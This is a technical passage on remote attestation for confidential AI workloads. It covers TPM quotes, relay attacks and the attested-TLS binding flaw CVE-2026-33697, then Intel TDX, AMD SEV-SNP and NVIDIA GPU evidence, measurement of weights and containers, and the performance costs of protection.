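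1. The server sends its EK certificate and the public part of its AK.
2. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key.
3. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it for the EK, together with a hash of the AK's public part.
4. The TPM decrypts the message but releases the secret only if it currently holds a key with that exact hash.
5. The server returns the secret to the verifier.

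The hash also covers the AK's attributes, which mark the key as restricted and unable to leave the TPM. A TPM will not load an outside key with those attributes. A correct answer therefore shows that the AK and the EK are in the same genuine TPM. The verifier runs this check once per AK and can then issue its own certificate for the key to rely on in later exchanges.

Remote attestation depends on how securely the manufacturer handles the device's keys. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a manufacturer who generates keys outside the device has to protect both the generator and the path from it to the chip. Anyone who copied a key on the way could forge evidence.

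### One exchange, from nonce to key release

With the AK established, the company's exchange could run as follows:

1. The rented server asks for the decryption key, and the verifier replies with a new nonce $n$.
2. Software on the server creates a temporary key pair with the public key $pk$ and asks the TPM for a quote.
3. The TPM signs the quote with its AK.
4. The server sends the quote, the PCR values, the event log and $pk$.
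5. The verifier checks the AK's certificate chain, the signature, the nonce and the log, and then compares the measurements with its policy.
6. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the model's key with $pk$ and sends it.

In simplified form, the quote is

$$Q = \mathrm{Sign}_{AK}\big(H(n \,\|\, pk),\; H(\text{PCR values}),\; c\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $c$ counts the TPM's resets. If $c$ changes between two quotes, the TPM has reset in the meantime, normally because the machine restarted. The quote contains only a hash of the PCR values, so the server has to send the values themselves alongside it. For network devices that contain TPMs, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, describe a complete attestation workflow.

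Each check in step 5 blocks a different attack. If the verifier didn't check the certificate chain, an attacker could use a program that imitates a TPM to sign any PCR values with the attacker's own key. If the verifier didn't check the signature, the operator could change the values before sending them. In the earlier toy example, the machine with the modified bootloader had a PCR value of 739, and the operator would only have to replace it with 212.

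The nonce check blocks old quotes only if the verifier picks a new nonce each time. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, used the same nonce every time, according to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker needed full administrator rights on a monitored machine to replay old quotes, but an attestation system is supposed to detect intruders with that access.

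The event log is unsigned, so the verifier has to replay it and check that the result matches the signed PCR values. Otherwise, an attacker could edit the log unnoticed.

The policy comparison may be the easiest check to leave out by accident, because the cryptographic checks all pass without it. A genuine TPM will correctly sign a record showing that a server started malware. The policy must also specify which PCRs the quote covers. If the server can choose, an attacker with a malicious bootloader can leave out PCR 4, which records the bootloader.

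The quote also covers $pk$, because otherwise the operator could forward a valid quote, substitute a different public key and receive the model's key. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) describes a subtler version of this mistake in Constellation, Edgeless Systems' software for running clusters of confidential virtual machines. Constellation tied the connection's public key to the server's TPM but not to the TPM's PCR values. An insider at the cloud provider with enough privileges could intercept a new machine during setup and add a machine they controlled to the customer's cluster. Edgeless Systems fixed this in version 2.5.2.

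Also, if the server fails a later check, the key server can refuse further requests but cannot take back the key it has already sent.

### Relaying evidence from a healthy machine

A verifier can make all of these checks and still accept a quote from the wrong machine. Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Malware on the user's computer forwards the nonce to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine TPM and the approved software. The attacker's computer returns a valid quote, and the malware presents it as coming from the user's computer.

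Credential activation doesn't prevent a relay attack, because the attacker's TPM holds both keys. Relaying is still a concern for protocol designers. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol that lets a TEE check the application connecting to it, is designed to stop relaying, tampering and forgery.

One remedy is to know in advance which keys belong to which machines. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices instead of trusting every device a manufacturer has made, and that an owner with many devices can act as their endorser. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies this idea to TEEs. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the evidence. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. A customer who rents the server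 still has to trust the organisation's list of identifiers.

Even a perfect list doesn't stop every relay. If the attacker forwards the request to the server the customer wants, the identifier matches even though the customer's connection may end at the attacker's machine. To rule this out, the evidence has to depend on something specific to the connection.

### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

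Most encrypted connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS. It opens with a handshake, in which the client and server each send one half of a Diffie–Hellman calculation and derive the same shared secret. They use the secret to encrypt the rest of the handshake, in which the server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Both sides can derive the key that will encrypt the client's actual data only after the server's last handshake message.

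Several systems send attestation evidence inside this handshake. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform for AI, is a well-documented case because its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, published the details. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce $n$ in its opening message. The server, a confidential virtual machine, generates a key pair for this one connection and requests evidence that contains

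$$r = \text{SHA3-512}(pk \,\|\, n)$$

where $pk$ is the new public key. The server puts the evidence in its certificate. The client recalculates $r$ and rejects the connection if the two values differ.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, reports an analysis of this binding and six others. The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, express the property they tested as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

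$$\forall\, ev, x, y:\quad \text{Client}(ev, x) \wedge \text{Server}(ev, y) \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

If a client accepts evidence $ev$ on a connection with secret $x$, and a server produced $ev$ on a connection with secret $y$, then $x$ and $y$ must be the same. If they can differ, an attacker can move evidence from one connection to another.

The researchers tested this for three secrets: the Diffie–Hellman shared secret (level 1), the client's handshake key (level 2) and the client's data key (level 3). Any design that achieves a higher level also achieves the lower ones.

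| Value included in the evidence | Where it appears | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random number from the client's ordinary TLS opening message | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known system | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | No known system | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known system | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known system | 1 |
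| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, demonstration code | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An early version of a draft internet standard | 1 |

Sardar classifies all seven as insecure, since none reaches level 2 and only level 3 protects the client's data. The basic difficulty is that the server has to send its evidence before the data key exists. The researchers propose another binding that reaches level 2, but they doubt that evidence sent inside the handshake can reach level 3 without further assumptions. Their model leaves out connections that start from a key the two sides already share.

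The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. It received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 on March 26, 2026. Besides the systems in the table, it affects two TLS libraries from Privasys. The demonstration code belonged to a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. The project's repository was archived on July 22, and the draft standard, *draft-fossati-tls-attestation*, was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published its own security notice on July 29, with a severity score of 7.4.

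According to Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the flaw, but had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

A successor to the withdrawn draft has a new binding and adds a way to attest again after the handshake. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that the new binding still permits relaying because it does not include a shared secret. At the end of August, they also listed 11 more potential vulnerabilities in this kind of attestation, with estimated severity scores of up to 9.8. Developers had confirmed three of them.

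### What the attacker needs

The published descriptions of CVE-2026-33697 seem to conflict on how hard it is to exploit. According to the vulnerability record reproduced by OpenCVE (2026), an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key. Sardar's draft describes failure "even without physical access" and doesn't mention a stolen key in its summary.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different bindings. If a nonce is the only binding in the evidence, as in Meta's system, an attacker can defeat the attestation without stealing a key. The slides by Sardar and colleagues show the attacker forwarding the client's nonce to a genuine machine and returning that machine's evidence. The attacker must be between the client and the server, have a genuine machine that will answer, and get past any other check the client makes on the server's identity.

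If the evidence also contains the server's public key, as in Cocos AI and Contrast, simple forwarding fails. The server must sign the handshake with the matching private key, so the attacker has to obtain that key. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker must steal it while the client is waiting. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the key never leaves the TEE, and what is known so far supports that claim.

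Physical access is only one way to steal the key. The record also lists side-channel attacks and transient execution attacks, which exploit how processors run instructions ahead of time and may need only software. Sardar and colleagues add bugs in the server's own code, and designs in which someone outside the server supplies its private key and could keep a copy. "Without physical access" is therefore accurate, but for Cocos AI it would be inaccurate to say "without breaking anything else first."

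The score of 7.5 is for the case with the stolen key. It assumes an attacker who already has some access to the machine and can carry out a complex attack, and the record lists only Cocos AI, so the score is a poor guide to the risk in Meta's design. Comparing it with the scores of other attacks can't support Sardar's conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because Sardar's table gives no score for TEE.fail, a physical attack that can expose the attestation keys of some processors.

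### Attesting after the handshake

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly argues that the flaw leaves the hardware root of trust intact. The evidence in these attacks is genuine, but the protocol fails to tie it to the right connection. Van Lare was replying to press coverage that treated the flaw as a failure of the whole field, such as SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers also assume that the signing hardware is sound. However, when the binding includes the server's public key, the attack starts with a private key leaking from a machine that was supposed to protect it, so the hardware's other weaknesses still matter.

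Sardar's remedy is to finish the handshake first and attest afterwards. By then, both sides have the data key, and the server can request evidence that depends on it. In April 2026, Sardar listed no known attacks on this approach, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof. The approach also suits long connections, because the client can ask for new evidence at any time.

Miladinovic and colleagues see a drawback, because data can start to flow before the client has checked anything. A client can avoid this by waiting. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which automates the wait without changing TLS. A gate on the client's side lets the opening message through and holds back everything else the client sends. Meanwhile, the server produces evidence about its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. The gate releases the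 held data if the evidence passes and discards the data if it doesn't.

Van Lare prefers to attest before any connection exists. The verifier gives a shared secret only to machines that pass, which then use it to authenticate their connections. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product built this way. This design avoids the timing problem, but the secret has to reach the right machine, which requires a key bound to the evidence, just as in step 6 of the company's exchange. If the secret later leaks, an attacker can use it on any machine. Attesting early is also not safe in itself, since Sardar's April comparison lists known replay and diversion attacks on TLS designs that sign their evidence before the handshake. In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends up at a different machine from the intended one.

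### If the signatures or hashes fail

Every step so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find a harmful file with the same hash as an approved one. Even if that holds, an attacker may be able to construct two files with the same hash. A dishonest developer could then submit a harmless program for approval and install a malicious one with a matching hash. In 2017, researchers produced two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. Many TPMs can still keep a set of PCRs based on SHA-1, so a verifier should require the SHA-256 set.

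Breaking the signature method would do more damage. Most TPM keys use RSA or elliptic curves, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker who did this for a single AK could forge quotes from one TPM, while one who did it for the manufacturer's certificate key could certify any number of fake TPMs, and credential activation would accept them all.

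Forged signatures threaten only decisions made after the attacker can forge them. But an attacker who records the key server's message and copies the encrypted weights today could decrypt both years later if the message used one of the older methods. If the model will still have value by then, moving to quantum-resistant encryption is more urgent than moving to quantum-resistant signatures.

The TPM specification added quantum-resistant methods in March 2026, but a verifier benefits only when the whole certificate chain uses them, because an attacker will target whichever signature is easiest to forge. The new signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a standard quantum-resistant method, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. For attested TLS, Sardar's April slides describe an ongoing debate over whether to use the new methods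 alone or with the old ones.

If one of the older methods failed suddenly, a verifier's owner could remove it from the policy within hours. A server whose TPM supports only that method would then fail every check until somebody updated or replaced the TPM.

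## Evidence from confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Even if the company's key server checks a TPM quote from the rented server and finds that the keys, the nonce, the log and every measurement are correct, the company shouldn't send the decryption key. These checks show that the server started the cloud provider's approved hypervisor, but even an approved hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory. An administrator could use it to copy the weights, and every measurement would still look correct.

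Giving the company's virtual machine its own TPM doesn't help much. On an ordinary cloud server, that TPM is a program the operator runs, so the operator can read its keys or send it any measurements. The operator's firmware, hypervisor and administrators therefore stay inside the trusted computing base (TCB).

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts memory with a key the hypervisor never receives, and the processor's trusted components measure what started and sign the measurement. As *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) notes, this removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. The operator still starts the virtual machine, supplies its disks and network, and can switch it off at any time.

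### Intel TDX

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a special processor mode and separates the trust domain from the hypervisor. To start a trust domain, the hypervisor gives the module the first pages of memory, which normally contain virtual firmware. The module hashes these pages and their addresses into a value called MRTD, and finalizes this value before the virtual machine runs its first instruction. A dishonest operator can supply malicious firmware, but doing so changes MRTD.

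Measurements of the later stages of startup go into four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which are extended in the same way as a TPM's PCRs. Typically, the firmware records its settings in RTMR0 and the program it starts in RTMR1. The bootloader records the kernel's options and initial files in RTMR2, and RTMR3 is free for applications.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS, tested these registers on Google Cloud. The testers packed the kernel, its initial files and its options into a single file, calculated RTMR1 in advance and found the same value in the live quote. RTMR2 stayed at zero because there was no separate bootloader to fill it. A verifier has to know that a zero value is normal for such an image.

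Producing a quote takes several steps:

1. Software in the trust domain chooses 64 bytes of its own data, usually a hash that covers the nonce and a public key, and requests a report.
2. The processor authenticates the report with a secret that never leaves the chip, so only software on the same processor can check it.
3. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program outside the virtual machine, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. The result is the quote.
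4. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with the processor's Platform Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel has issued a certificate.

The verifier follows this chain from the quote through the attestation key, the PCK and an intermediate Intel key to Intel's root key. It has its own copy of the root key, and it downloads Intel's revocation lists and Intel's data on which firmware versions have known flaws. The quote includes MRSEAM, a measurement of the TDX module itself.

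Intel keeps a copy of one of the two secrets it builds into each processor. According to CENSUS, Intel can certify attestation keys itself, so customers should check the measurements instead of relying on a verification service's result. Checking them helps against a careless service, but it wouldn't expose a forged quote, because a forger can write the expected measurements into it. A TDX customer therefore has to trust Intel not to forge evidence, as well as to build the processor correctly.

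### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD uses a separate small processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, to measure the virtual machine. As the hypervisor hands over the first pages of memory, the secure processor updates a launch digest. In simplified form,

$$D_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_i \,\|\, H(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{address}_i\big)$$

so the content, order and position of every page affect the result. The digest becomes final when the launch ends, and SEV-SNP has no runtime registers for what follows.

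Engineers commonly cover the kernel in one of two ways. The hypervisor can place hashes of the kernel, its initial files and its options in one of the first pages. The digest then covers the hashes, and the virtual firmware rejects any file that doesn't match them. Alternatively, a virtual TPM can run inside the confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels within the machine, and software at the highest can protect the TPM from both the guest operating system and the cloud operator. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which uses this arrangement to run AI agents.

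The secure processor signs the attestation report with a key called the VCEK, which it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from the versions of its firmware. Older firmware cannot derive the key for a newer version, so an attacker who reinstalls a flawed version can't sign as the corrected one. AMD certifies the VCEK through an intermediate key and a root key. Some cloud providers use a different AMD-certified key that identifies the provider instead of the chip.

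| | Host TPM | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes the measurements | Host firmware and software | TDX module, then the guest's own software | Secure processor |
| First measurement of the guest | None | MRTD, normally the virtual firmware | Launch digest, normally the virtual firmware and initial processor state |
| Later startup stages | Host's stages, in PCRs | Guest's stages, in RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None, unless the guest adds kernel hashes or a virtual TPM |
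| Evidence about the layer below the guest | Host firmware and hypervisor | Hash of the TDX module and security versions | Firmware and microcode versions |
| Signing key | TPM's attestation key | Attestation key certified by the PCK | VCEK |
| Left out | The guest's contents | Host hypervisor, devices, and files nobody measures | Host hypervisor, devices, and files nobody measures |

With TDX and SEV-SNP, leaving out the hypervisor is deliberate, because the customer no longer has to approve it.

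### The GPU's identity and firmware

The processor does not protect the GPU's memory, where the weights and prompts must be unencrypted while the model runs. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, identifies this memory as the only place the data would lack hardware protection if the GPU's confidential mode were off.

NVIDIA introduced its GPUs' confidential computing mode with the H100 but has published few details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting messages and comparing the results with patents. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s but could protect only one GPU at a time.

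During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, one of its small internal processors checks NVIDIA's signature on the next processor's firmware. Some boards add an external chip that also checks the first firmware to run. The driver inside the virtual machine supplies part of the GPU's firmware at every startup, but the GPU won't run a modified copy.

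The GPU then derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, much as DICE does. The identity key, which has its own certificate, signs one for the attestation key. Three more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root, so the full chain has five.

Next, the driver and the GPU open an encrypted session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets components identify themselves, report measurements and agree on keys. Gu and colleagues and CENSUS both found that, on an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret. They use different keys for each direction of traffic and for programs with different privileges.

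The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. A counter for each channel makes an old message fail if an attacker resends it.

A firewall also closes the host's usual route to the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by attempting about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned data, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

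### Checking the GPU's report

The GPU's signed report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. A verifier checks it as follows:

1. It collects the certificates from the GPU and the driver but uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
2. It asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
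3. It sends the GPU a nonce, receives the report and checks the signature and nonce.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for the stated versions and checks their signatures.
5. It compares the 64 records with the values in those files.

The verifier can run inside the virtual machine, or the customer can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed token. Either way, NVIDIA makes the GPU, publishes the reference values and reports whether a certificate is still valid.

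The GPU refuses work until software in the virtual machine switches it to a "ready" state after a successful check. CENSUS found that the signed report doesn't record this state. A remote customer therefore has to rely on the virtual machine's measured software to make the check before starting the workload.

### Tying the two reports together

A valid TDX quote and a valid GPU report do not prove that the virtual machine is using that GPU. The GPU report does not identify the virtual machine, so an attacker could pair a quote from one server with a report from a GPU in another. Using the same nonce in both shows that the two devices responded to the same request, but not that they are in the same server.

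CENSUS used a certificate to link the TDX quote to the GPU's evidence. The server creates a key pair and puts a hash of its new certificate, along with the client's nonce, into the quote. The client checks the quote and then requests the GPU's evidence over a connection that uses the same certificate, so it knows that the measured virtual machine supplied the evidence. However, the server chooses the nonce for the GPU, so the client depends on the server's program to request fresh evidence and to use the GPU that the evidence describes.

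The virtual machine's evidence must cover the GPU driver, because the GPU's report covers firmware that the driver loaded but not the driver's own kernel code. A malicious driver could set up a session with a genuine GPU, pass on a valid report and leak the session keys. CENSUS suggests Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which measures files as the system uses them, or dm-verity, which checks each block of a disk against a hash tree.

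In composite attestation, a single service handles both the CPU and GPU reports. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS and includes NRAS's signed result in its own token (Intel, 2026). If NRAS is unavailable, the customer gets no token. A local verifier avoids the call to NRAS during attestation, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference files and certificate status. Intel also offers GPU-only checks but warns that they are not a complete confidential computing solution.

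A combined token still depends on the virtual machine running the right software. In Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, the confidential virtual machine and the GPU attest to each other before they exchange data. The customer can then check the virtual machine's measurement to learn whether it runs the code that enforces this mutual attestation.

### Leaks between the processor and the GPU

Attestation can show that the GPU's protection is on, but not that the protection covers everything sent over the connection. Gu and colleagues therefore examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100:

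| Traffic | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and other details readable and open to change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted, but the time taken can reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a fault occurs |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory management | Most of it encrypted, but one channel's queue and completion signals unprotected |
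| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, and completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the key software is closed-source |

In the first case, an operator who changed the queue positions might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands without being able to read them. Forging a completion signal could make the driver believe that the GPU had erased memory when it hadn't. The researchers described these as possible manipulations and did not demonstrate an attack that recovered weights or prompts. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining details and hiding the timing differences.

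The "unknown" in the last row matters most to the company, because CUDA carries the weights and prompts. The researchers saw CUDA request encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* adds some direct evidence from the next generation. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from a GPU to the processor, the testers recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. That is strong evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk data on this route, though it doesn't show whether every small control message has the same protection.

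### Adding containers and model weights to the evidence

A launch measurement covers what the virtual machine contained when it started. Operators usually load the model server and the weights later, often from a network, so virtual machines that run different models can have the same launch measurement.

The most direct remedy is to measure them before use. On a TDX machine, a loader could hash the weights and extend RTMR3:

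$$\text{RTMR3}_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}\big(\text{RTMR3}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{SHA-384}(\text{weights})\big)$$

A later quote includes the result. On SEV-SNP, the loader could use a virtual TPM instead. Hashing a large model sequentially can be slow, taking 200 seconds for 400 GB of weights at 2 GB per second. To save time, the loader can split the file into blocks, hash them in parallel and record a single hash of the list of block hashes. The result is only as reliable as the loader, so the earlier measurements must cover the loader.

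Encryption gives the model's owner a simpler check. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the owner controls which encrypted weights an approved loader can decrypt. A customer such as the law firm never sees the key, so it needs the evidence to include a hash of the weights, and someone has to tell it which model that hash represents.

Containers, the packages in which companies usually ship server software, need similar treatment. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system called Confidential Containers for clusters run by Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers. Each group of containers gets its own small confidential virtual machine. That machine downloads and unpacks the container images inside its encrypted memory, so the host cannot inspect or alter them. A policy can restrict which images the machine accepts.

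The policy therefore has to be part of the evidence too. Both TDX and SEV-SNP have a field that can hold a hash of the policy. The operator's hypervisor fills in this field before launch, and nobody can change it afterwards. Since the operator chooses the value, the verifier has to compare it with the expected hash.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a cluster administrator in an ordinary Kubernetes setup can open a command line inside the confidential virtual machine and read its data without changing the launch measurement. Their system adds a guest kernel module that measures the AI application after launch and signs the result. A separate service gives the application its keys only if the measurement passes, and the guest kernel runs with its memory-dump features disabled. The protection depends on the kernel keeping out someone who already has full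 administrator rights and therefore many ways to attack it.

Omega extends the evidence to AI agents, whose behaviour depends on parts from several suppliers. Bodea and colleagues combine hashes of the agent's program, its model and any LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a model) into one identity. Starting a separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds in their tests, too long for agents that start on demand. Omega therefore runs many agents in one virtual machine, measures only the parts that change and reuses the earlier platform measurements.

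### From one GPU to a rack

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Early software for the H100 could protect only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. As Gu and colleagues explain, this mode encrypts traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between processors and devices, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections inside the server could read the data passing between the GPUs. The switches are also part of the TCB, so a verifier needs evidence about them.

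NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support came later. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 list confidential computing on Blackwell with only one GPU per virtual machine. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

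By mid-2026, Intel's and NVIDIA's tools supported several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Intel's documentation from June describes how to attest up to eight H100s or B200s in one request, which returns a result for each GPU and one overall result. The Blackwell benchmark ran models on eight protected B200s, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the same support for the newer B300.

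The Vera Rubin NVL72 goes further, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a model's owner runs a dedicated machine without a hypervisor and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. No published study of Rubin is yet as detailed as the study by Gu and colleagues, so NVIDIA's description is the main evidence for how far Rubin's protection extends.

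Running a confidential workload across several servers remains harder. Normally, a network card can copy data directly into a GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor at each end. The study didn't measure the resulting slowdown, which could be considerable for a training run that uses thousands of GPUs.

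### What the protection costs

The benchmark compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each pair of runs used the same disks, models and GPUs, and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was a TDX trust domain.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% less throughput |
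| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% less throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

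(A token is a word or part of a word.) The GPU's arithmetic itself was almost as fast as before. Most of the cost on one GPU came from sending it work, because each instruction to start a job took about 12 microseconds longer. The paper turns this into a simple rule:

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx \text{number of submissions} \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

vLLM, a common program for serving models, made about 185 submissions per step. The rule predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time, close to the measured 2.28. It did less well on the paper's own synthetic test, where 181 submissions should also have cost about 2.2 milliseconds but actually cost 3.7. The authors say to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and with eight GPUs they measured about 31.

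Serving software can avoid most of this overhead by recording a whole sequence of jobs and submitting it at once. In the synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The first two rows of the table also reflect another change, which copies each new token in a background task so that the GPU doesn't have to wait. These rows use different models, and fixed delays matter less for a larger model, so the software changes may not explain the whole difference.

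When a workload uses several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 11 to 18%, depending on the method, and made small writes take about four times as long. It slows training more than most serving because training GPUs exchange more data. It slows serving long answers the least because the GPUs exchange data most heavily while the model processes the prompt.

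NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on B300s running a large Qwen model. NVIDIA's headline figure of up to 98% of normal performance is fair for some workloads but too optimistic as a general estimate. On an older H200, Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses of 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 concurrent requests. They also used a small model and different serving software, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the older GPU.

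These percentages exclude the time it takes to start a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once at startup and adds no delay to individual requests. That holds only if the customer doesn't ask for new evidence during the session.

### Controllers, network cards and storage

The evidence so far covers the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs. Most of the 21 firmware entries in the DGX B300's list belong to other parts, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), the network cards and the drives.

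Some of these parts can stay outside the TCB without putting secrecy at risk. A network card that carries only encrypted traffic doesn't need to be trusted, and neither does a drive that stores only encrypted data, but the software must encrypt the data first. NVIDIA says Confidential Containers does not cover network security, storage security, application flaws, or an operator shutting down the workload.

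The BMC has more power, since it can restart the server and, on many machines, install new firmware. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who reaches the GPU's settings through the BMC. The GPU's signature checks and report are meant to catch modified firmware even in that case. An operator still wants evidence about the BMC itself, because an attacker who controls BMCs could disable thousands of servers or keep control after their operating systems are reinstalled.

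SPDM can supply some of this evidence. A controller, network card or drive that supports it can present a certificate, respond to a nonce and sign its firmware measurements, as the GPU does. In many servers, the BMC collects these reports over an internal management network. The BMC can't forge the devices' signatures, but it can withhold a report, and it can't prove its own integrity. The results normally go to the operator, and a customer inside a virtual machine can usually request evidence only from the devices assigned to that machine.

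A newer standard, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), will make device evidence more important to customers. It lets an approved device read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffers and could restore fast transfers between servers. It would also put the device inside the TCB, so the virtual machine would have to check the device's identity and firmware before granting access. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

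Each device also needs a root of trust that can measure its firmware and protect its signing key. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open-source design for a block that manufacturers can build into a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU or network card. It checks and measures the chip's first firmware and derives keys as DICE does. OpenTitan, led by the non-profit company lowRISC, offers a design for a complete security chip, which could sit beside a BMC and check the BMC's firmware before it starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that researchers have also recommended both designs for a processor that would enforce limits on how people use AI chips.

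Both designs are public, so outside engineers can check them for mistakes. However, a customer can't easily tell whether a factory built a particular chip to the published design, and still has to rely on the manufacturer's certificate for that.

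## How a verifier decides which measurements to accept

Suppose the company's key server has received evidence from a confidential virtual machine, and every signature and nonce is correct. The evidence includes MRTD, the 48-byte hash of the virtual machine's firmware. The company still can't decide whether to release the decryption key, because the hash alone doesn't show whether the firmware is last week's security update or a modified copy that sends every prompt to the operator.

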